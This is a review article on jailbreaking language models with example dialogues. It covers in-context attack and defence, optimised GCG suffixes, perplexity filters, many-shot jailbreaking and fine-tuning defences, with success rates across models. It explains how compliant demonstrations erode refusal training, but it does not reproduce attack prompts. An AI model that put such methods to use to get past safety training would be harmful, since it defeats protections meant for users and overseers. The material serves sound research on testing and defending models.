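# In-context attack and in-context defense: how example dialogues weaken or strengthen refusal in language models

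## In-context learning, refusal training and the two methods

In-Context Attack (ICA) and In-Context Defense (ICD) change how often a large language model refuses harmful requests by placing a few example dialogues before the request, without retraining the model. In ICA, the assistant in the examples complies with harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to comply with the next one. In ICD, the assistant in the examples refuses, which makes the model more likely to refuse. Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang of Peking University introduced both methods in October 2023.

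A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and all the response tokens before it. A paragraph added near the top of the input can therefore change the probability of everything the model writes, and both methods rely on this.

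A model's input is called the prompt. Zou and colleagues point out that a chatbot's user controls only their own message, which the software wraps in a template with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) above it. The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Many models of 2023 had room for a few thousand tokens, enough for a handful of example dialogues. Windows have since grown a great deal, so many more examples fit.

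### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

A model's weights are the internal numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers set them first by pre-training the model on a very large body of text, then by fine-tuning it on smaller, chosen data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safety fine-tuning as training a pre-trained model on additional data to make it safer. A related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the weights to increase a reward signal based on people's judgements of the model's responses.

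Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers need it because pre-training text comes largely from the internet and contains a lot of objectionable material, which the model learns to reproduce. After refusal training, the model answers harmful requests with a stock reply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I'm sorry, but as a large language model I can't do that". The training already mostly worked against plain requests in 2023. When Zou and colleagues put 388 harmful requests directly to five commercial models, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 complied with none.

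In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the lines "bread: pain" and "sea: mer", then "house:", a model will very probably continue with "maison", although no instruction mentioned French. Each example is called a demonstration, or shot. The effect lasts only as long as the demonstrations stay in the context window, and two people can use the same model at the same time with demonstrations that encourage opposite behavior.

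Developers want both kinds of learning, but the two are in tension. In-context learning is useful because the model's behaviour follows the prompt, while refusal training is supposed to produce behaviour that stays the same whatever the prompt contains. Refusal training makes harmful responses improbable but doesn't remove the model's ability to write them. Zou and colleagues describe current safety training as a repair to models that can already produce harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

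### Nonsense suffixes and the filter that caught them

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, typically by setting up a scenario that led the model to misbehave. These prompts used ordinary language, but they took ingenuity to write and often failed on new cases. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the process with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a short string of tokens, 20 in the main experiments, to the harmful request. A program revises the string over 500 rounds, keeping substitutions that make the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Once a reply has begun that way, the model tends to continue complying.

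The search needs the weights of some model, but not necessarily the one under attack. A single suffix optimised on four open models, versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, got GPT-3.5 to comply with 47.4% of the test requests, GPT-4 with 29.1% and Claude 2 with only 1.8%. The result was alarming because one string could work on many requests and on models whose weights the attackers had never seen.

The suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that they look like gibberish. A standard quantity, perplexity, captures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ its logarithm is

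log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the average, over all tokens, of minus the log-probability that the model gave to each one. Fluent prose scores low and a random string scores high. Jain and colleagues built a filter on this in September 2023. It computes the perplexity of each incoming prompt and flags the prompt if the value exceeds a threshold. A second version checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that a short burst of nonsense cannot hide in a long, fluent message.

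Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou's group had published with GCG, so all of AdvBench's plain requests pass. The filter detects strange text, whether or not it is harmful. Across five open models, it let through at most 1% of the prompts that carried a GCG suffix, and the windowed version let through almost none. However, the basic filter also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions and the windowed one about 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a system that drops whatever it flags. They suggested passing flagged prompts on to other defences.

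They also tried to beat their own filter, by rewarding the optimiser for low perplexity as well as for an agreeable reply. The optimiser could not manage both. At the strongest setting that left the attack any force, only 20% of the attacks got past the windowed filter. (This part of the finding did not last. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports an attack, re-optimised against a perplexity filter, whose prompts scored lower than natural ones.)

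In October 2023, the strongest automatic attack produced text that no person would write, and a perplexity filter, a statistical check that needs little compute, could detect it. Wei, Wang and Wang asked whether ordinary language could achieve the same effect. Such a filter is likely to miss text that reads normally, and later evidence from a related problem supports this. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in emails that Google's Gemini models retrieve, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that generates unreadable tokens but poorly against one that generates readable text.

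### The definitions of ICA and ICD

Write x for the request at issue, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the request and the response in the i-th demonstration. With k demonstrations the model receives the prompt

[x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x]

and produces a response to x. In ICA every xᵢ is a harmful request and every yᵢ complies with it. In ICD every xᵢ is again a harmful request, and every yᵢ refuses. Nothing else changes. The same k requests could serve for both methods, and swapping the responses would turn one into the other.

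A model gives response y to request x with probability p(y | x) when it sees the request alone, and with probability p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x) when k demonstrations come first. ICA succeeds to the extent that its demonstrations raise the probability of compliant responses, and ICD to the extent that its demonstrations raise the probability of refusals.

The demonstrations need not resemble x. In the French example, the model picked up the relation between the two columns and applied it to "house", which it had not seen translated. Here the relation is between a harmful request and the assistant's response. A dialogue in which the assistant refuses to help with a burglary is meant to make the model more likely to refuse a request for malware, and in ICA, compliance on one topic is meant to carry over to another. Someone can therefore write the demonstrations once and put them before any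 request.

ICA and ICD are symmetric in form but differ in use. ICA requires control over the part of the prompt that comes before the target request. ICD requires only that the developer can prepend text to users' messages, which anyone building a product on a language model can do, even a company that rents the model and has no access to its weights. An attacker can also discard a failed attempt and try again, whereas a developer's demonstrations precede every message, and most messages are harmless. If two refusals at the top of the prompt made the model reluctant to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the defence would be raising false alarms, as the perplexity filter does.

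Each demonstration takes up room in the context window and adds to the cost of every query, so a developer has reason to stop at one or two, while someone making a single harmful request has much less reason to keep the prompt short. Jain and colleagues, who were considering short suffixes, remarked that context windows were so large that they put practically no limit on attackers. In ICA, however, the window caps the number of demonstrations, k. Later researchers pushed k into the hundreds under the name many-shot jailbreaking.

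Wei, Wang and Wang claim four practical advantages for the attack. One set of demonstrations can be reused across requests. The attack takes a single forward pass (one run of the model on the finished prompt), whereas an optimiser needs a long search. The text is natural language, so it should get past filters that look for gibberish. Neither the attack nor the defence requires access to the weights. They make much the same case for ICD as a defence, arguing that a developer can add it to a finished model without further training.

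The saving in computation is the easiest of these advantages to accept. Jain and colleagues put the budget of the original GCG attack at 513,000 model evaluations across two models. Not needing the model's weights is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because GCG suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones; ICA spares the attacker the search on the open model. Fluent text easily passes a perplexity filter, but a filter that classifies text by its content should detect a prompt containing several dialogues about plainly harmful subjects. The claim about natural language does not cover that kind of filter.

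### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure both methods by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. An attacker wants a high rate. A defence is useful if it lowers the rate while the model still answers harmless questions.

It is hard to decide what counts as an answer. Zou and colleagues counted a test as a success if the model made "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior", and they acknowledged that judging this could require a human. Researchers who need to score thousands of responses use one of two shortcuts. The simpler one is to search each response for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and count a success if none appears. This method is fast and exactly repeatable, but it counts a response that wanders off topic without apologising as a success, and one that apologises and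 then answers anyway as a refusal. The other shortcut is to have a second language model read the request and the response and judge whether the response is harmful. A judge model can catch both kinds of error, but it also makes its own, and its verdicts depend on which model is used and what instructions it receives.

The GCG experiments show how much the criterion for success can affect an attack's reported success rate. One part of AdvBench requires the model to output an exact harmful string, while the other counts any attempt to comply with a harmful instruction. On the open model Vicuna-7B, an older optimiser called AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and 95% of the instructions. The tasks also differ, so the gap is not purely due to scoring.

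The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Zou and colleagues reported a rate of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 with a single suffix, and 86.6% when they counted a request as broken if any one of several suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, they checked eight responses per request and counted the attack as successful if at least one complied. Both are sensible ways to model a persistent attacker, but the resulting rates are not directly comparable with those from a single attempt.

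### The two versions of the paper

The Peking University paper has two versions that differ a good deal. The first, dated 10 October 2023, has three authors and tests ICA on Vicuna-7B, which was easy to jailbreak. AutoPrompt, using one suffix meant to work on many requests, succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B but on 35% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model of the same size with firmer refusal training. Success against Vicuna alone therefore gave little indication of how well ICA would work on a better-defended model.

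The revision of May 2024 partly met that objection. It added two authors, tests on more models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and a theorem on how a few demonstrations can shift a model's behaviour. Other papers cite both versions under the same title, so a figure quoted for "ICA" may come from the early tests on Vicuna or from the later, broader set.

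## Experiments with one to twenty demonstrations

### Harmful demonstrations

In the first tests of the attack, reported in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and Wang (2023) put up to five demonstrations before each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and sent them to Vicuna-7B. Without demonstrations, the model answered none of the requests. With one to five demonstrations, the attack success rate was 10%, 12%, 18%, 31% and 44%. Wei and colleagues picked the demonstrations at random but always added them in the same order, so the effect of having four demonstrations, for example, can't be separated from the effect of the fourth one's content.

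A perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate from 99% to zero but left ICA's at 44%, because ICA's prompts had an average perplexity score of 1.36, far below the filter's threshold of 5.06. ICA also took about five seconds per request, while GCG needed 30 minutes of optimisation.

Five demonstrations were too few to show how effective the attack could be. In the 2024 revision, Vicuna complied with 87% of the requests after ten demonstrations. GPT-4 complied with 0% after one demonstration, 1% after five, 46% after ten, 79% after fifteen and 81% after twenty.

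*EasyJailbreak* (2024), an independent rerun published two months before the revision, took its settings from the original papers, which for ICA probably means five demonstrations. At this length, the result depends mostly on which model is attacked. The success rate was 1% on GPT-4 and 51% on Vicuna-7B, close to what Wei and colleagues had found with five demonstrations. It was 75% on Mistral-7B and zero on GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2.

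One weakness of the AdvBench figures is that the demonstrations and the target requests came from the same repetitive benchmark. *HarmBench* (2024) counts only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's roughly 500 requests, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that several dozen of the requests ask for help building a bomb. One of the five demonstrations from 2023 is also about building a bomb. Some targets may therefore have been near-copies of a demonstration, which makes the results weaker evidence that compliance on one topic carries over to another.

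The other weakness is the scoring. In 2023 Wei and colleagues followed the GCG experiments and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrases. *EasyJailbreak* compared scoring methods on 400 responses labelled by people. Phrase matching was right only 67% of the time and counted 40% of the failed attacks as successes, while GPT-4 Turbo as a judge was right 93.5% of the time. The Vicuna result probably still holds, since the 51% in the rerun came from a GPT-4 Turbo judge.

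The revision also compares ICA with other attacks on HarmBench, a newer and more varied set of harmful requests. ICA's success rate averaged 59.8% across five open models and reached 65% on GPT-4. Some of these successes aren't due to the attack, since the rate without any attack was already 19% on Vicuna and 11% on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues copied the rival attacks' scores from published results instead of rerunning them, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The rise from 11% to 65% on GPT-4 doesn't depend on the rival attacks' scores.

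The results above are all for models from 2023. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that plain harmful question-and-answer demonstrations, the format ICA uses, had a 0% success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Two refusals against optimised attacks

To test the defence, Wei and colleagues put one or two refusals before the user's message and then attacked the model by other means. In the revision, two refusals cut the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama-2. They were much less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell only from 59% to 48%.

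A likely reason for the difference is that a GCG suffix is tuned to one particular prompt, and adding two dialogues at the top changes that prompt. If so, an attacker who tunes the suffix with the refusal dialogues already in place should regain much of the lost success rate. The 2023 version includes this test, and the table gives its success rates for GCG suffixes made on the same model they attack.

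| Target and attack | No defence | Two refusals, suffix made without them | Two refusals, suffix made with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, one suffix per request | 91% | 6% | 61% |
| Vicuna-7B, one suffix for many requests | 96% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, one suffix per request | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, one suffix for many requests | 88% | 0% | 17% |

The paper's best-known defence result, a fall in attack success from 91% to 6%, is in the middle column and applies to an attacker who doesn't know that the refusals are there. Against an adaptive attacker, success falls from 91% to 61% in the 2023 version and from 95% to 75% in the revision, so the two versions mostly agree when the attacker is the same. On average across the models in the revision, two refusals cut the success rate of adaptive GCG from about 65% to 40%.

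Even the adaptive figures may overstate how well ICD works. In 2023 the per-request attack ran for only 50 rounds, to save computation, whereas the original GCG ran for 500. Wei and colleagues warned that the defence might fail against longer searches and suffixes.

Many real attackers can't optimise against the target because they don't have its weights. Wei and colleagues also tested this case, by tuning suffixes on Llama-2 with the refusal demonstrations in place and using them on Vicuna, and the reverse. At most 4% of these attacks worked. However, they gave no success rate for the same transfer without the demonstrations, so it is unclear how much ICD contributed to the low rate.

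Other groups have found the defence weaker, at least on Vicuna. *SafeDecoding* (2024) reports that one refusal reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 70%, whereas Wei and colleagues had reported a fall from 91% to 20% with one refusal. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 54%, and that of DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, stayed at 100%. On Llama-2, the same refusal reduced the success rates of all six attacks to 0%. *SafeDecoding* used a refusal from outside AdvBench "to avoid dataset leakage". Overlap between the refusals and the test requests could explain part of the gap on Vicuna, though the two groups' set-ups also differed in other ways.

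Wei's group later considered a fixed set of refusals too rigid. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested ICD on Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. ICD lowered the average success rate of transferred GCG suffixes from 34.9% to 9.9%, and of PAIR from 33.3% to 21.5%, much the same pattern as before. Against Skeleton Key, a jailbreak Microsoft described in 2024, the average fell only from 53.4% to about 41%. On Qwen, Skeleton Key's success rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%, although with 100 test requests a rise of that size could be due to chance.

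Chen, Wei and colleagues then built a system that looks up refusals resembling the incoming prompt. Once its collection included refusals of Skeleton Key prompts, the average attack success rate fell to 20.4%. Example refusals seem to protect best against attacks similar to the ones they refuse, which is a problem for the original idea of writing one or two refusals and using them for every prompt.

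Examples have also helped against prompt injection (hidden instructions in retrieved data). The Google DeepMind paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* cites Wei and colleagues for a defence that explains such attacks and shows both good and bad responses to them. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, this defence cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to 14.9%, though some of that drop may be due to the explanation rather than the examples.

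### Refusals against harmful demonstrations

The revision also combines ICA and ICD in one prompt, with two refusals first, then ten harmful demonstrations, then the target request. The attack still succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 87% without the refusals.

Despite this reduction, attacks still succeed more than half the time, even with the short context windows then available. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICD lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1 only from 63.5% to 55.0% in a test with 32 harmful demonstrations.

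### The cost to ordinary users

ICD adds little computing time. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that running time with ICD was less than twice the undefended time, and the *SafeDecoding* team measured an increase of 1% in time per token.

The effect on usefulness is less clear. For the revision, Wei and colleagues measured it with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to open-ended instructions out of 10. The *SafeDecoding* team also used MT-Bench. With one example refusal placed before the prompt, Vicuna's score rose slightly, from 6.70 to 6.81, but Llama-2's fell from 6.38 to 3.96. The same refusal had blocked every attack on Llama-2, and the team suggested that over-sensitive defences caused the drop. Newer models seem to be less affected. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that ICD lowered Llama-3.1's MT-Bench score from 7.1 to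 6.9 and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78.1 to 77.2.

None of these benchmarks was designed to measure unnecessary refusals, so a model could refuse many harmless but sensitive requests and still score well on GLUE. *JailbreakBench* (2024) provides a suitable test because it pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Wei and colleagues did not run such a test. The closest evidence comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A single refusal example raised Llama-3.1's rate of unnecessary refusals only from 9.0% to 9.2%. However, they placed that example after the user's request, whereas ICD places its examples before it.

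### Refusals combined with a system prompt

Developers who add example refusals to a product usually already have a system prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) studied how the two interact in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared a role prompt, which tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, with a task prompt, which tells it that its task is to give safe responses. Both prompts also tell the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers added to each prompt either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals.

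The models came from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Huawei Pangu families, and most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues applied each of six handwritten jailbreaks to every AdvBench request, which gave 3,120 prompts, and had a separate safety model judge the responses. The table shows the share of safe responses with each system prompt alone, and the change in percentage points after adding demonstrations. Qwen3-8B-Think is the version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

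| Model | Role prompt | + harmless | + refusals | Task prompt | + harmless | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

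Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help role prompts by up to 4.3 points and hurt task prompts by up to 21.2 points. Both figures come from the harmless exchanges. With refusals, the change ranged from +4.5 to −13.2 for role prompts and from +0.1 to −15.9 for task prompts.

Wang and colleagues report that refusals raised the average for role prompts by 2.2 points and lowered it for task prompts by 8.7, but the first average leaves out the reasoning model and the second includes it. Over all five models, the average effect was −0.9 points for role prompts and −8.7 for task prompts. Over the four without explicit reasoning, it was +2.2 and −6.9. Refusals therefore did more damage with the task prompt in both comparisons, but the evidence that they help a role prompt is thin. Across all four of the study's benchmarks, the average effect on role prompts was slightly negative, at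 −0.6 points for harmless exchanges and −0.9 for refusals, with much larger variation between cases.

Wang and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain this, but they did not look inside the models to check them. The first is that a role prompt describes a character, and examples of that character behaving well give the model more evidence about whom to imitate. The second is that a task prompt is an instruction, and every added example competes with it for the model's attention (the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one). But a role prompt is also text at the top of the context, so extra examples should dilute it just as much. They answer that the role is spread over several words that reinforce each other, but they tested only one wording of each prompt, so the difference could come from the wording.

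The study also doesn't test refusals without a system prompt, so it doesn't test ICD on its own. Its strongest practical result is that adding examples of good behaviour can weaken a defence that already works. Qwen3-8B's safe responses fell from 93.1% to 82.4% when three refusals were added to the task prompt.

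## Experiments with dozens to hundreds of demonstrations

During 2023, the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used hundreds of demonstrations in the attack that Wei's group had tried with at most twenty. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, a model from Anthropic, the company behind the research.

The team tried three kinds of request: requests for plainly harmful help, for example with weapons or disinformation; yes/no questions that probe for personality traits such as psychopathy; and harmless questions, which the assistant in the demonstrations had answered with insults. Five demonstrations had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations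 were also enough for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B.

A separate part of the team wrote its own code for the attack and tested it on HarmBench. The attack succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other jailbreak in that benchmark.

Developers can insert the invented assistant turns through a model's API, but Anil and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not allow this.

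### The power law

A success rate of 0% at five demonstrations does not predict the rate at 256. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, harmful responses become more likely only once the number of dialogues passes a certain point. To see what happens before that point, Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful response. A lower NLL means a more likely response, and it can show an increase from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which no practical number of test responses would reveal.

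Averaged over many prompts, the NLL followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height at which the curve starts, and Anil and colleagues call it the intercept. The exponent, α, sets how fast the curve falls as demonstrations are added. K is a floor that the NLL approaches but never crosses, however long the prompt gets. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −α. (The formula has no value at n = 0, so describing the intercept as the model's behaviour without any demonstrations, as the team does, is slightly loose.)

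The numbers below are invented for illustration. K is zero throughout, and each cell gives the NLL followed by the matching probability.

| Demonstrations | C = 8, α = 0.5 | Higher intercept: C = 16, α = 0.5 | Smaller exponent: C = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (0.03%) | 16.0 (0.00001%) | 8.0 (0.03%) |
| 16 | 2.0 (13.5%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 6.1 (0.2%) |
| 64 | 1.0 (36.8%) | 2.0 (13.5%) | 5.3 (0.5%) |
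| 256 | 0.5 (60.7%) | 1.0 (36.8%) | 4.6 (1.0%) |

Doubling the intercept makes the harmful response thousands of times less likely after one demonstration, but an attacker can undo this by using four times as many demonstrations. Reducing the exponent has no effect at one demonstration but a large effect at 256. Raising the floor, K, would also help at any number of demonstrations. With K at 3, for example, the probability of the harmful response could never exceed about 5%.

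The probabilities in the table are easiest to interpret for one-word answers. A harmful response several paragraphs long has an NLL in the hundreds even when the model complies readily, because there are many other ways to word it. The power law therefore tracks how strongly the demonstrations push the model towards compliance but doesn't convert directly into a success rate.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, including tests of trivia and logic. They take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it will be hard to remove the weakness without damaging an ability that users want. But a shared curve is only suggestive, since different processes can produce power laws.

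"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful response. This was worrying in 2024 because developers were expected to keep building larger models.

### Content, length and order

Anil and colleagues took the target requests from one category, deception, and the demonstrations from others, which avoided the overlap between demonstrations and targets that weakens the AdvBench results. The attack failed when all the demonstrations were about discrimination, but when they covered every category except deception, it worked about as well as with the usual mixture. Most of the other categories they tested showed the same pattern. Compliance therefore carries over to new topics, but this seems to require varied demonstrations.

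Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no such benefit from variety. They tested Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and demonstrations on a single topic worked about as well as a mixture. They took their demonstrations from public datasets, while Anil's team had a model without safety training write new ones, and they suggest this may explain the different results.

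Kim and colleagues argue that the length of the prompt matters more than its content. When they filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful demonstrations, the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many tokens the prompt contained. The rate peaked early, at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. On the Llama models, harmless dialogues and meaningless filler text worked at least as well as harmful dialogues.

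If this held generally, it would undermine the account of many-shot jailbreaking as learning from examples, since filler text contains no compliance to learn from. But most of these prompts also included an instruction to play a malicious role, which is itself a jailbreak. When the instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted, though they weakened somewhat at the greatest lengths. The results are good evidence that a long context makes refusal less reliable in a model already under attack by other means, but much weaker evidence about what demonstrations do by themselves. They also rest on only 50 test requests.

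In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, published in June 2026, Dai and Patel tested the effect of the demonstrations' content more cleanly. They mixed harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request. They used up to 128 demonstrations and 1,404 harmful test requests, and ran each request with two random selections of demonstrations. The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from several stages of its training.

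Dai and Patel varied the mix of harmless and harmful demonstrations within a fixed total to test whether models learn a general rule that the assistant complies with everything. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance rose clearly as the share of harmful demonstrations grew. If the models had learned such a rule, only the total number of demonstrations would have mattered. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance barely changed with the mix, although the small differences were statistically significant with 32 or more demonstrations.

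They then held the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, added harmless ones and fitted the equation

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1),

where H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless demonstrations make the model less likely to comply. It came out at −0.20 for Gemma and −0.18 for Llama. On these fits, 31 harmless demonstrations roughly halve the odds that either model answers a harmful request. For OLMo the coefficient was indistinguishable from zero, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was slightly positive, at 0.03.

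It is a little surprising that the harmless demonstrations helped, because they were everyday requests unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel suggest that they strengthen the impression of a helpful and harmless assistant. Results from different versions of OLMo show that their effect depends on training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless demonstrations made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, with a coefficient of 0.09. This effect disappeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

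The order of the demonstrations also mattered. With 32 of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came right before the target request. Moving them to the start of the prompt lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle had almost the same effect, so compliance seems to depend on whether the last few demonstrations are harmful.

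Some models still learn from the demonstrations when they refuse. When every demonstrated response began with the same neutral word, Llama copied that word in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma often copied a demonstrated opening phrase when it complied, but almost never when it refused. Refusal appears to override the whole response in Gemma, while in Llama the demonstrations can still influence the format.

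Kim's group found that harmless dialogues were at least as effective as harmful ones on Llama-3.1, whereas Dai and Patel found that harmless dialogues protect the model. The most obvious difference between the two set-ups is that Kim's group instructed the model to play a malicious role. Dai and Patel's result deserves more weight as evidence of what demonstrations do, because they left that instruction out and used far more test requests. However, their prompts did not reach the lengths at which Kim's group saw the second rise.

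### Refusals and warnings in a long prompt

ICD does poorly against attacks of this length. Anil and colleagues report that, against 205 harmful demonstrations aimed at the deception category, placing example refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate on Claude 2.0 only from 61% to 54%. In Wei's own test, two refusals produced a much larger drop against ten demonstrations. The models differ, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but a defence that depends on a few examples would likely weaken when the attacker can supply a hundred times as many.

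The position of the refusals may add to the problem, since all the harmful demonstrations come between them and the target request. Dai and Patel's results on order suggest that this is a bad place for examples a developer wants the model to follow.

A plain warning worked far better. When Anil and colleagues added text before and after the incoming prompt that cautioned the model against being jailbroken, the attack's success rate fell to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. Unlike ICD, the warning is an explicit instruction and appears on both sides of the prompt, and the experiment can't show which of these differences explains the better result. A warning attached to every message might also make the model treat long but innocent prompts, such as a teacher's list of worked examples, as attacks. Anil and colleagues didn't measure side effects and left this trade-off to future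 work.

### Training against long attacks

Developers who control a model's weights can try to remove the weakness through training. Anil and colleagues tracked how the power law changed during ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning (on example responses) and reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the intercept but left the exponent roughly unchanged. (One figure caption in the paper describes a decrease in the intercept, but the main text describes an increase, which fits the finding that harmful responses became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations.) Training therefore moved the model from the first column of figures in the illustrative table to the second, though the third would be the better result.

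They then fine-tuned a model on many-shot attack prompts with up to ten demonstrations, each prompt paired with a harmless response. In a separate experiment, they included prompts of this kind in reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. In tests with up to about 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed, as before.

A higher intercept still makes an attack harder. When K is zero in the formula, multiplying C by some factor multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by that factor raised to the power 1/α. Doubling C therefore means an attacker needs four times as many demonstrations when α is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many when α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but they worry that an attacker can combine demonstrations with another jailbreak,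 which lowers the intercept again.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply, and the rest were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, meant to preserve the model's other abilities. In half of the attacks, they used invented labels instead of the official markers that show who is speaking. A company hosting a model can strip those markers from users' messages (input sanitization), so an attacker would have to make up labels.

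Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged the responses. The table gives the share they considered appropriate after 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set. A range means the judges disagreed.

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78–79% | 96% |
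| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The second and third sets came from sources not used in training, so the improvement was not limited to familiar requests. The slope changed too. As demonstrations were added, the NLL of the bad response stopped falling on the second and third sets and the insults, but still fell slowly on the first set. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on the first set would begin at around 256 demonstrations. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context limit in their set-up.

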